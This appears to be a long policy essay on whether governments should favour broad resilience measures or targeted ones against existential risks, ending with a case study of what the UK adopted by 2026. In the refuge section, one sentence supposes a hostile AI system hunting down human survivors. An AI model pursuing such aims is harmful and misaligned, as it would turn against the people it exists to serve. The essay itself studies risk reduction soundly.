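In *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2015), the philosopher Karim Jebari considered how to guard against "black swan" extinction events, which nobody foresees until they happen. Ordinary risk analysis multiplies the probability of each outcome on a list by its severity, so it can't assess an outcome that isn't on the list. Jebari proposed borrowing from safety engineering instead. Engineers can't list every way a bridge might fail, so they build it to carry more than the expected load and add independent barriers so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole structure.

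For humanity, Jebari's extra barrier would be a set of isolated, self-sufficient and continuously manned underground refuges. Continuous occupation matters a good deal for unforeseen hazards, because a refuge where people already live can work without warning, whereas an empty bunker is useless unless people have time to reach it. Jebari also discussed the psychological and social strain on the occupants, who might spend years underground waiting for an unknown disaster.

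Beckstead argues that submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already offer much of the protection that a refuge would. If so, a refuge would make the difference only in a disaster that killed all of those people, or left them unable to rebuild, but spared those in the refuge. Some engineered pandemics might do that. A hostile AI system that was looking for survivors probably wouldn't spare the refuge. Nobody knows how many unforeseen hazards would, so a refuge is useful only against those unknown hazards that people can outlast underground, while food stocks and spare hospital staff are useful against other kinds.

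### Vulnerability and exposure

Another way to prepare for unknown hazards is to look at what they would damage. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, take a formula from disaster studies and apply it to extinction:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is the weakness in human society that lets the hazard do harm, and exposure is the contact between them. An earthquake, for example, is a risk only where buildings or institutions stand in an earthquake zone (exposure) and would fail in an earthquake (vulnerability). The formula is more of a checklist than a calculation, since nobody has units for the three factors. It shows that a government can lower the risk without changing the hazard, and perhaps without knowing what the hazard is.

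Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for a steady supply of food and air. Others exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of refuges and of alternative foods for a volcanic winter. People create others by accident, for instance by growing the same few staple crops everywhere, which would help an engineered crop disease to spread. Governments keep some on purpose. A country that is ready to launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack accepts a higher chance of accidental war in return for a stronger deterrent.

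They also argue that civilisation could end in a "boring apocalypse", a slow collapse with several causes, none of which would look like an existential risk by itself. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a related criticism of the whole field, that it studied hazards too much in isolation and neglected vulnerability, exposure and how one failure leads to another. They wanted researchers to assess risk as a property of complex systems.

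The criticism seems fair, because a list of separate hazards leaves out combinations. But neither work estimates how much of the total risk comes from combinations or slow decline. The past collapses that Liu and colleagues draw on also destroyed particular societies while people elsewhere carried on. Liu and colleagues concede, too, that a few hazards would be so large that vulnerability and exposure would hardly matter.

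Reducing vulnerability isn't always a broad measure, either. Growing a wider range of crops might help against several diseases, including ones that don't exist yet, but taking missiles off launch-on-warning is a highly targeted policy.

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues offer a more practical way to find the weaknesses that several hazards share. They divide a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the breakdown around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. Asteroid impacts, huge eruptions and nuclear wars have different causes, but all three could ruin harvests worldwide, so a planner who considers them one by one may undervalue alternative foods. Avin and colleagues also caution, as advocates of broad measures sometimes don't, that covering several risks doesn't by itself make a policy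 a higher priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk still matter.

### Choosing without probabilities

Nobody knows the probability of an unforeseen hazard. Policy analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or even the right model of the problem. Some of them, including Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, recommend a rule called robust satisficing. Someone who follows it first decides what would count as good enough, then picks the option that meets that standard across the widest range of scenarios. Maximising expected value, by contrast, means weighting each outcome by its probability and picking the option with the best average.

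The rules can rank the same options differently. The following table gives invented figures for the share of each risk that each of three policies would remove. A government can afford only one of the policies.

| | Frontier AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war and huge eruptions | Unforeseen hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate of the risk | 10% | 3.33% | 0.11% | 3.33% |
| Larger crisis capacity (broad) | 1% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
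| DNA synthesis screening (targeted) | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing of frontier AI (targeted) | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If "good enough" means removing at least 1 per cent of every risk, a government using robust satisficing would choose crisis capacity, the only policy that reduces the unforeseen hazard at all. A government maximising expected value would multiply each share by the size of the risk and add up the row. Its choice would then depend on whose estimates it believes, as the next table shows.

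| Assumption | Crisis capacity | DNA screening | AI licensing | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 0.37 points | 0.67 points | 1.00 points | AI licensing |
| AI risk three times lower | 0.31 points | 0.67 points | 0.33 points | DNA screening |
| AI and engineered pandemics both ten times lower | 0.13 points | 0.07 points | 0.10 points | Crisis capacity |

On Ord's figures, unforeseen risks aren't nearly enough to make crisis capacity the best choice. For crisis capacity to match AI licensing, the unforeseen risk would have to be about 24 per cent, seven times Ord's estimate. Alternatively, crisis capacity would have to remove about 22 per cent of the unforeseen risk, rather than the 3 per cent the table assumes.

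Robust satisficing doesn't always favour the broad option either. Suppose "good enough" means removing at least 0.1 percentage points of total risk on every line of the second table. Crisis capacity and AI licensing both meet that standard, so the rule doesn't choose between them, although licensing removes nearly three times as much risk on Ord's figures. A government could also aim for robustness by minimising regret, which means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best option. Crisis capacity could fall short by up to 0.63 points, and either targeted policy by up to 0.33.

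In *Tough Enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad raised two challenges to the rule. The first is that robust satisficing may seem sensible only because people tacitly assume that an option which does well in more scenarios is more likely to do well, which brings back the probabilities they claimed not to have. In the first table, for example, counting each of the four columns once gives a nuclear winter the same weight as AI. The second is that people could look for the best option and still take robustness into account, so they may have no reason to stop at one that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad also considered arguments for the rule and used them to choose between versions of it.

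I think the rule is most useful as a check. If a policy looks best only on one person's estimates, a minister has a reason to hesitate before spending the whole budget on it. The rule can't show that broad measures are better in general, because its result depends on which scenarios and what threshold the analyst chooses.

### How broad measures can go wrong

All of this assumes that the entries for crisis capacity are positive and that somebody could estimate them. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives reasons to doubt that anybody could. Forecasts get less accurate over longer periods, and even experts in politics and economics often do little better than chance. Small initial differences may lead to very large ones later. It is hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their own choices over centuries, though Tarsney allows a possible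 exception for the founders of family fortunes. Effects may also fade, so a good institution founded today might make no difference to whether good institutions exist in the distant future.

Ignorance therefore counts against broad measures as well as for them. The man in 1500 couldn't have predicted the telephone or what his pupils would do. Advocates of a government risk office can reply that they don't need to predict the distant future, because the long-term benefit would follow if the office made extinction less likely over the next few decades. But that is still hard to show for a measure that works through many other people. The equivalent claim for DNA screening has fewer steps to check.

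Broad measures can also do harm, because a power that protects people against one hazard may create another. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI-assisted surveillance. It might stop a rogue scientist from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government identify people to repress. It might even reveal the location of nuclear forces that a country thought were hidden, which would weaken deterrence and make war more likely.

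Economic growth is a more disputed case. Beckstead made a rough calculation in which speeding up development by one year lowers the chance of extinction in a nuclear war by one in a hundred million. If the future is expected to last ten billion years, that would be worth 100 expected years of civilisation. He admitted that someone else might produce an equally plausible calculation with the opposite result, but thought it unlikely that the effects would cancel out.

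Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster growth usually improves humanity's chance of survival. In their simplest model, each level of technology has its own hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at that level. If H is the total of the hazard rate over all future time, the chance of surviving indefinitely is e⁻ᴴ. Faster progress lowers H by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level, provided the hazard rate eventually falls far enough for H to be finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. They add that a richer society will give up more consumption for safety, which could make the risk rise at first and then fall.

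The result depends on everything speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster growth can otherwise lower the chance of survival. Suppose the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, H is 2 and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, H is infinite and the chance is zero. They also consider a case where the danger comes from the first trial of each new technology, as in Russian roulette. Acceleration then only brings the same trials forward, while stopping would avoid some of them.

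According to the *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, and that real governments may not behave as well as the model's planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current model is robust to his criticism. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* found that other, equally reasonable assumptions could easily overturn the earlier model's conclusions. Given this evidence, an advocate probably shouldn't ask for either faster or slower growth as a way to reduce existential risk.

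The broad measures that advocates usually request carry much less risk of backfiring. A food reserve gives nobody the power to repress anyone, and an official who writes assessments has very little power. Targeted measures can also do harm. Liu and colleagues mention spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, which could backfire badly if interrupted. They also worry that a simple technical fix may let politicians feel they have dealt with a problem when they have closed off only one route to disaster.

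Scale is a more serious problem. Avin and colleagues argue that conventional disaster responses, such as recovery funds and compensation, are inadequate where there is little time to react and no second chance. The principle of "building back better" is also inadequate, because it assumes there will be survivors to rebuild. Plans can fail in much smaller disasters, as Britain's influenza plan did against Covid-19. A measure that copes with floods, strikes and power cuts may therefore look robust when it has been tested only against ordinary shocks. Advocates who want general resilience to reduce the risk of extinction would have to ask for it at a specified scale, such as enough food for a year without a harvest, or a power grid that staff could restart without outside help.

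### Looking for the unknown

Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new dangers, is also a broad measure, but it makes targeted ones possible. Once a scan has found a danger, somebody can design a policy for it. One way to search is to use the classification by Avin and colleagues, pairing each critical system with each way in which a failure could spread and asking whether anything might produce that combination. One of their examples is a virus that infects several species of fish and travels on ocean currents. Most pairs will reveal no new danger, but a pair that nobody has studied is a sensible place to look.

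Scanning can find only dangers that somebody can imagine, a published list of them might give ideas to people who want to do harm, and a warning is useless if no department acts on it. Still, a small team costs far less than a refuge or a year's supply of food, and it can be useful without seeing a century ahead. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, when nobody knew how to make one and a policy against them would have been pointless. By 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard had applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction, and a government scanning for new dangers would have had eleven years before Hiroshima to decide what to do.

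## Which approach wins political support more easily?

Szilard's patent could have helped only a government willing to spend money on a danger before it had hurt anyone. Elected politicians may have little reason to do that. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded federal spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness.

### Do voters want preparedness?

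Healy and Malhotra used county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. For each county, they added up the disaster damage and the federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness over the three years before each election, then estimated how the spending affected the vote for the president's party. They compared each county with itself at other elections and removed national swings, so that a place that always floods or always votes Republican wouldn't distort the result.

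Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

That seems a bad bargain for the public. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and preparedness spending $670 million over two cycles, so an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Flood defences keep working after that but wear out, so Healy and Malhotra allow for 6 per cent depreciation and 4 per cent interest a year, which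 puts the total return at about $15. The margin of error is wide, with their standard error implying a return of anything from about $1.60 to $13 for the single cycle. They also warn that the next project would probably return less than the average one.

The $15 figure, often cited in support of preparedness in general, is weak evidence for crisis capacity. Healy and Malhotra separately examined spending on emergency response, such as firefighter training, emergency-management grants and contingency planning, and found no clear effect on later damage. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, and they counted only damage to property and crops, whereas trained crews may mostly save lives. The measurable return came from other kinds of preparedness, which include flood control and protecting particular places from known hazards.

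Healy and Malhotra also tried to find out why voters ignored preparedness. Delay doesn't seem to be the main reason, because voters didn't reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term either. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not when it paid for clearing a town's debris. But they had no data on news coverage, so they couldn't tell whether voters didn't care about preparedness or had never heard of it.

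Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In 2021 they surveyed 2,932 American adults, selected by quota rather than at random. They told respondents that in disaster prevention the government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", and that more spending might mean higher taxes. Asked whether to prioritise prevention or relief, 69 per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. Clear majorities put prevention first even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government.

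Each person also rated a hypothetical governor running for re-election. If the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, the share who would "definitely" vote for them rose by 9.9 percentage points. Doing the same for relief added only 1.5 points.

The two results are compatible, because everyone in the survey knew what the governor had done and most real voters would not. Gilens and colleagues also looked for evidence from real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects, but one more defeat would have brought the figure below 75 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that voters don't dislike preparedness, but it doesn't show that they will actively reward it.

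Politicians may also misread their voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. Gilens and colleagues report that people in the same research, once they knew what their state was spending, wanted about six times as much for both. An advocate might therefore help just by showing a minister the polling.

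### After a disaster

Disasters can move preparedness up the agenda for a while. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls them focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. A group that already has a proposal can then offer it as the answer to a problem everyone has just seen. Attention soon fades, and funding often falls with it, a pattern that pandemic specialists call the cycle of panic and neglect.

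The United States after Covid-19 looks like an example. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that President Biden's Build Back Better bill originally included $2.7 billion to prevent pandemics, but no longer did when it became the Inflation Reduction Act. Another law, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, added only about $2 billion. Public support also fell a little. When Gilens and colleagues repeated part of their survey with 2,104 people in 2023, support for more spending on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, and support for more relief by 3.0, though people still strongly preferred prevention to relief.

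A focusing event doesn't always lead to preparedness. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics concentrated on the government's failure to help victims, which was partly why the agency came to focus on relief. People who have lived through a disaster also seem no keener on preparedness than others.

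When money for preparedness does arrive, it tends to go to the hazard in the news. In the election cycle after the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal preparedness spending doubled from $1.75 to $3.55 a person, but the increase came from grants to fire departments, mostly with terrorism in mind. Without those grants, spending fell from $1.59 to $0.53. (Some of the new fire equipment would presumably have been useful in an earthquake too.)

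Advocates of broad measures get more opportunities to make their case, because almost any flood, blackout or epidemic can illustrate the need for better crisis capacity, as Covid-19 did in Britain. But they have to make it while others are demanding protection against the particular hazard that has just struck. Someone who wants DNA synthesis screening may have to wait much longer for a relevant scare, but ministers would then already be receptive to the proposal. Extinction itself cannot be a focusing event, so advocates of either approach depend on smaller disasters and near misses.

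### What each approach offers a politician

Broad and targeted measures are both forms of preparation, so they share the weakness that Healy and Malhotra found. They differ in the other benefits they offer politicians and in who is likely to object. The next table gives rough judgements for five of the requests described earlier.

| Request | What a politician could show for it within one term | Who might object | Who would run it |
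|---|---|---|---|
| Government chief risk officer | A list of gaps, some of them embarrassing | Departments that want to control their own plans | Nobody, until the government creates the post |
| Food reserves | Full warehouses, and payments to farmers | The finance ministry, because of storage costs | The agriculture ministry |
| Pathogen-agnostic surveillance | Earlier warning of ordinary outbreaks | People worried about cost or privacy | The health ministry |
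| DNA synthesis screening | A law against an easily explained danger | Firms and laboratories that face costs or delays | A health or science ministry |
| Licensing of frontier AI | A law against a danger people have heard of | Developers, and politicians who fear falling behind other countries | Probably a new regulator |

Broad measures look easier to pass because they provoke little open opposition, but few people have a strong reason to support them. Extra emergency staff are useful every winter, no industry loses much, and neither party has a strong reason to object. But nobody sees the disaster that a chief risk officer prevents, and if several departments share the credit, no minister will fight for the budget. Officials inside the government may also oppose a new post, and they can delay it without arguing against it in public.

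With a targeted measure, a minister can name a specific danger and usually put a department in charge of it. But the measure also gives a company with lawyers and lobbyists a reason to try to stop it. If voters fail to reward preparedness mainly because they never hear about it, a public fight with an industry could at least get it into the news. A minister who wants to avoid conflict would still choose the risk officer.

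Food reserves have an advantage over the other requests because buying grain pays particular people. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters notice this kind of disaster spending, though their evidence concerned payments after a disaster, not purchases before one.

The effect on partisan conflict is harder to judge. In the 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, Republicans, Trump voters and people who distrusted government or experts were less supportive of pandemic prevention than of disaster prevention in general. This is consistent with the general label avoiding the dispute over Covid-19. But everyone answered the pandemic questions at the end of the same survey, so the difference may partly reflect the order or wording of the questions.

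The 2023 survey came closer to a proper test, because Gilens and colleagues randomly varied whether they asked about "natural disasters", "public health disasters" or both together. Support for spending on prevention was nearly the same for natural and public health disasters, and the preference for prevention over relief was somewhat stronger for public health disasters. So naming a single kind of hazard doesn't seem to reduce support.

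Both surveys were about ordinary disasters and general attitudes. General approval of "prevention" doesn't show whether voters would reward a politician for backing a particular measure, and Gilens and colleagues point out that support for specific measures can vary dramatically even when the threat is the same. A pollster could compare the two framings directly by describing a chief risk officer to half of a random sample and a DNA screening law to the other half. Each description would include the proposal's cost and the best argument against it, and respondents would then say whether they would vote for a politician who had backed it.

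### Appealing to what people already want

Advocates can also make either kind of measure more attractive by saying less about the far future. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, accepts that the far future matters enormously but doubts that many people will act for its sake. He cites a study by Johannesson and Johansson (1996) in which people discounted lives saved a hundred years from now at 8 per cent a year. At that rate, saving one life today is worth as much as saving about 2,200 lives a hundred years from now.

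Baum suggests two other ways to motivate people. The first is to point out that nearly all identified catastrophes could happen fairly soon, so preventing them would benefit people who are alive now. The second is to emphasise co-benefits, which are benefits unrelated to global catastrophe and which many measures have. Insulating a building saves money as well as reducing emissions, and a better public health system helps with outbreaks of every size. Advocates can then "mainstream" a measure by fitting it into something an organisation already does, as town planners do when they include storm surges in an ordinary development plan. Baum thinks that a large portion of global catastrophic risk, and probably a large majority, could be reduced in these ways.

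He doesn't put a number on that majority, and he asks for quantitative research on how large it is. He also concedes that some measures demand such sacrifices that only the far future could justify them. Depending on the details, his examples include:

- a high carbon tax
- immediate nuclear disarmament
- giving up a dangerous technology altogether
- blockading whole islands at the first hint of a pandemic
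- refuges that could keep going without any help from the surface

The concession about technology could be large, since AI makes up over half the sum of Ord's estimates. If making AI safe requires only more research and testing, the near-term argument is probably enough. If it means going without new medicines for decades, many voters may refuse, even though their own lives are also at risk.

Co-benefits help both approaches win support. Surveillance for new pathogens is fairly targeted, but it would also detect ordinary outbreaks. General resilience probably has the most co-benefits, but those co-benefits also make it easy for a government to plan only for familiar hazards, as in New Zealand's draft briefing. Mainstreaming may then win political support for a programme that no longer includes the measures that would have reduced existential risk.

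### The case from cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley go further than Baum and argue that advocates shouldn't ask governments to follow longtermism at all. Taken to its conclusion, longtermism could justify extreme sacrifices today for a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that accepted this might cut pensions and medical care to fund large salaries for scientists who stay out of dangerous fields, or underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters wouldn't put up with that for long, and Shulman and Thornley think it would be wrong to impose it on them.

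Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. US agencies already do this for major regulations, valuing a life by how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. Shulman and Thornley apply the method to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Ord estimates the risk over the century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe over the century (1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 1.85 per cent over a decade.

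Their package includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network to look for new pathogens in water, diplomacy on nuclear weapons and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost. With assumptions they consider more reasonable (a 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million a life and 3 per cent discounting), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

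The least certain figure is the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit the available evidence, and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They find it plausible that it would, and call this a low bar, but they don't attempt a full defence. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points, or 3 per cent of the risk they start with. But if the risk is ten times lower, as a sceptic about Ord's figures might think, the package would have to remove about a third of it to break even, which is a lot to expect from grants and diplomacy.

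Their argument about pandemics is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on Ord's estimates. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. Those measures account for about 94 per cent of the spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and AI safety for only about 3 per cent.

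Nearly everything in the package targets one class of danger. This may be because cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of how much a measure lowers the risk, and nobody has one for a chief risk officer. The office would be cheap. If it cost $10 million a year, on the same cautious figures it would pay for itself with about a one in 6.5 million chance of preventing a catastrophe during the decade. But almost any inexpensive idea could pass that test, so a finance ministry would have no particular reason to choose this one.

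The method also gives nuclear war priority over building refuges, because a nuclear war could kill billions of living people even if humanity would almost certainly recover, while refuges would save very few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. They calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, enough for extensive refuges.

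Some evidence suggests that people's concern for the future can grow. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), 23 per cent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences. However, giving that answer in a survey doesn't commit anyone to spending money, and people who give it may still be unwilling to pay for a bunker.

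Even a good ratio of benefits to costs may not persuade politicians. Healy and Malhotra estimate that preparedness for natural disasters returned about $15 for every dollar spent, yet the US government spent 16 times as much on relief. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that politicians have little incentive to act and that calls for action are unlikely to be popular while most people know so little about the risks. They hope committed campaigners will make up for this by doing work that benefits everyone but that few people would do out of self-interest.

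The government's cost-benefit procedures would also help the campaigners more with regulations than with spending. The presidential orders that require cost-benefit analysis apply to regulations, while most of the $400 billion package is spending that Congress would have to approve. A favourable analysis would therefore carry more weight for a rule that made firms screen DNA orders than for a new risk office or a larger emergency reserve.

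## What did the United Kingdom adopt when it was offered both?

The closest available comparison of the two approaches comes from Britain. After Covid-19, when ministers had strong reason to listen, one small group of advocates asked the government for both broad and targeted measures. The outcome shows which requests a fairly receptive government found easiest to grant. It was not a controlled experiment, because the requests differed in cost and ambition, and later events helped some of them far more than others.

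### What the advocates asked for

The most detailed broad proposal was in Toby Ord's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry. Ord borrowed the "three lines of defence" that many companies use, in which one group manages a risk, a second oversees the first, and a third audits the whole arrangement. (The phrase has nothing to do with the three defence layers against extinction.)

The first line would be eight units inside departments, each with two to six civil servants. The second would be a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks, whose Office for Risk Management would have 11 people, including the adviser. The adviser would be accountable for how every department managed its extreme risks, and would take charge of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Ord wanted somebody senior enough to make departments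 act, and more interested in extreme risks than in short-term emergencies or promotion. The third line would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, a legally independent body of 13 people that would audit and advise.

The eight units would cost £2.08 million a year, the adviser's office about £1 million and the institute £1.02 million. Ord added £4.14 million for the first changes the adviser would want to make, which brought his total to £8.26 million a year. He reported that about 20 experts were interested in working in the new bodies and philanthropists might contribute around £5 million.

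Ord's plan asked for general oversight of a good deal of work on particular hazards. Five of the eight units would each have dealt with one hazard or a closely related group: AI, biological threats, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, and the electricity grid. The biological unit was the most expensive, at £514,000 a year, and one of its suggested projects was to press for DNA synthesis screening. A later version, *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021), kept the structure and the cost but replaced the deputy adviser with a Chief Risk Officer.

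Ord, Mercer and colleagues (2021), in *Future Proof*, then put the same structure into a longer list of requests. They published it that June through the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, and aimed it at the coming spending review. They thought the government could make a great deal of progress for tens of millions of pounds, when Covid-19 had cost the country over £300 billion in 2020 alone. The Future of Humanity Institute, Ord's research group at Oxford, picked out six recommendations, two of them broad and four targeted:

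- **Risk management:** make extreme risks much more central to the government's risk processes, and set up the three lines of defence under a Chief Risk Officer.
- **Biosecurity:** take more care before "gain of function" research, which aims to make pathogens more virulent or lethal; offer a £3 million prize for clinical metagenomics, a technology that could help to identify new pathogens early in an outbreak; and create a National Centre for Biosecurity.
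- **AI:** spend more on technical safety research.

The Lords committee leaned further towards general resilience in its December 2021 report. According to PreventionWeb's summary, *Preparing for extreme risks*, the committee thought risks were becoming too unpredictable for a system that tried to forecast and mitigate them one by one. It considered generalised resilience the right response, with every part of society able to mobilise whatever happened.

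According to Wired-Gov, the committee had three main requests. It wanted an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a Government Chief Risk Officer, to set standards and audit preparedness. It also wanted the government to publish the less secret version of the national risk assessment, except where that would directly endanger national security, and Parliament to hold a yearly debate.

By the summer of 2022, ministers had failed to learn from the pandemic, according to the Institute for Government's *Managing extreme risks*. An update to the resilience strategy, promised for that spring, hadn't appeared, and interviewees suggested that senior people in government had not made it a priority. Departments struggled to prepare for rare events alongside their daily work. Few people outside government examined their plans, so gaps were generally discovered only in a crisis.

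The institute studies how government works and has no special interest in human extinction, but it too recommended a version of the three lines of defence. Departments would have kept daily risk management, and their top officials would have been explicitly responsible for it. A stronger Cabinet Office unit would have held them to account, and a powerful minister would have chaired a new cabinet committee on risks that cross departments. The institute also recommended that the government consider setting up an outside body like the Climate Change Committee or the Office for Budget Responsibility.

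### What the government adopted

The table compares the main requests with what the government had done by the end of 2026. The last column is a rough judgement of how closely they match. A close match doesn't imply that the request caused the result.

| Request | What the government did | When | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer, or deputy national security adviser for extreme risks | Created no such post; departments own the risks and a Cabinet Office directorate leads the system | Directorate formed in 2025 | Poor |
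| Independent body to audit preparedness | Piloted panels of outside experts, which the Cabinet Office convenes | December 2025 | Partial |
| Publication of the national risk assessment | Moved most of the risks into the public register | 2023 | Good |
| Yearly debate in Parliament | A minister makes an annual statement | Promised in 2022 | Partial |
| More attention to extreme risks | Published an analysis of long-term risks and planned for an unknown disease | 2025 and 2026 | Partial |
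| National Centre for Biosecurity | Funded a network of such centres | By 2026 | Good |
| DNA synthesis screening | Issued voluntary guidance | 2024 | Partial |
| More AI safety research | Founded the AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Good |

The government responded to the Lords committee in stages. In December 2022 it published a Resilience Framework, which took a "whole of society" approach, created a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office and promised the annual statement. The government didn't create the independent office or a chief risk officer, but it did more of what the committee wanted on openness. In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience noted that the public register now described 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, and that many had previously appeared only in the confidential assessment.

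In the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, the UK Government (2025) committed itself to a broad, all-hazards approach, alongside departments' plans for each risk in the national assessment. It also brought its long-term resilience staff and crisis managers together in a COBR Directorate, named after the committee in which ministers handle emergencies.

A year later, the Cabinet Office's implementation report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), listed a good deal of new crisis capacity. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, had brought together national departments, the devolved governments and local responders over three main days. A programme had trained more than 4,500 civil servants since 2023, including over 155 of the most senior. Staff had also assessed 23 national response capabilities, with a separate team assigned for the first time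 to challenge the findings.

The United Kingdom still has no accountable person of the kind Ord wanted. Responsibility remains with whichever department deals with a subject from day to day. The government has introduced "Chief Resilience Officers", but they work in five local areas, such as Cumbria and Greater Manchester, and have no authority over Whitehall. The COBR Directorate may be especially prone to the problem Ord hoped to avoid, because it is responsible for both long-term resilience and current emergencies. In the year to June 2026 it supported the response to a Middle East war, two terrorist attacks, three named storms, outbreaks of meningitis and hantavirus, and record heat.

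The government has made a little more progress on independent audit. The Cabinet Office has committed to having panels of outside experts scrutinise preparedness for crises that affect the whole system, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. But the Cabinet Office both organises the panels and leads the system they examine, whereas Ord and the Lords committee wanted someone independent to do the checking.

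The targeted requests did better. The government published a new Biological Security Strategy in June 2023 and founded the AI Safety Institute that November, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute supports the safety research that *Future Proof* recommended and also tests frontier models, sometimes before companies release them. It has also brought technical experts into government, which Ord had suggested in his evidence as a project for the AI unit. However, its access to frontier models depends partly on the United States government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked bodies outside the United States from testing such models, and that the institute had only resumed its tests by October 2026.

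Advocates wanted clear lines of responsibility for extreme risks in general, but the government has mostly set them for one hazard at a time. HSToday's *UK to Launch ‘Biothreats Radar’* reports that the biological strategy gave a dedicated minister the job of overseeing it. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* for 2023 to 2025 names the department responsible for each outcome, such as the Home Office for biological security at the border and the Ministry of Defence for microbial forensics.

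The government then turned to AI in late 2026. It raised the AI minister's job to Cabinet level, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Institute for Government had recommended a similar committee in 2022, but for all risks that cross departments.

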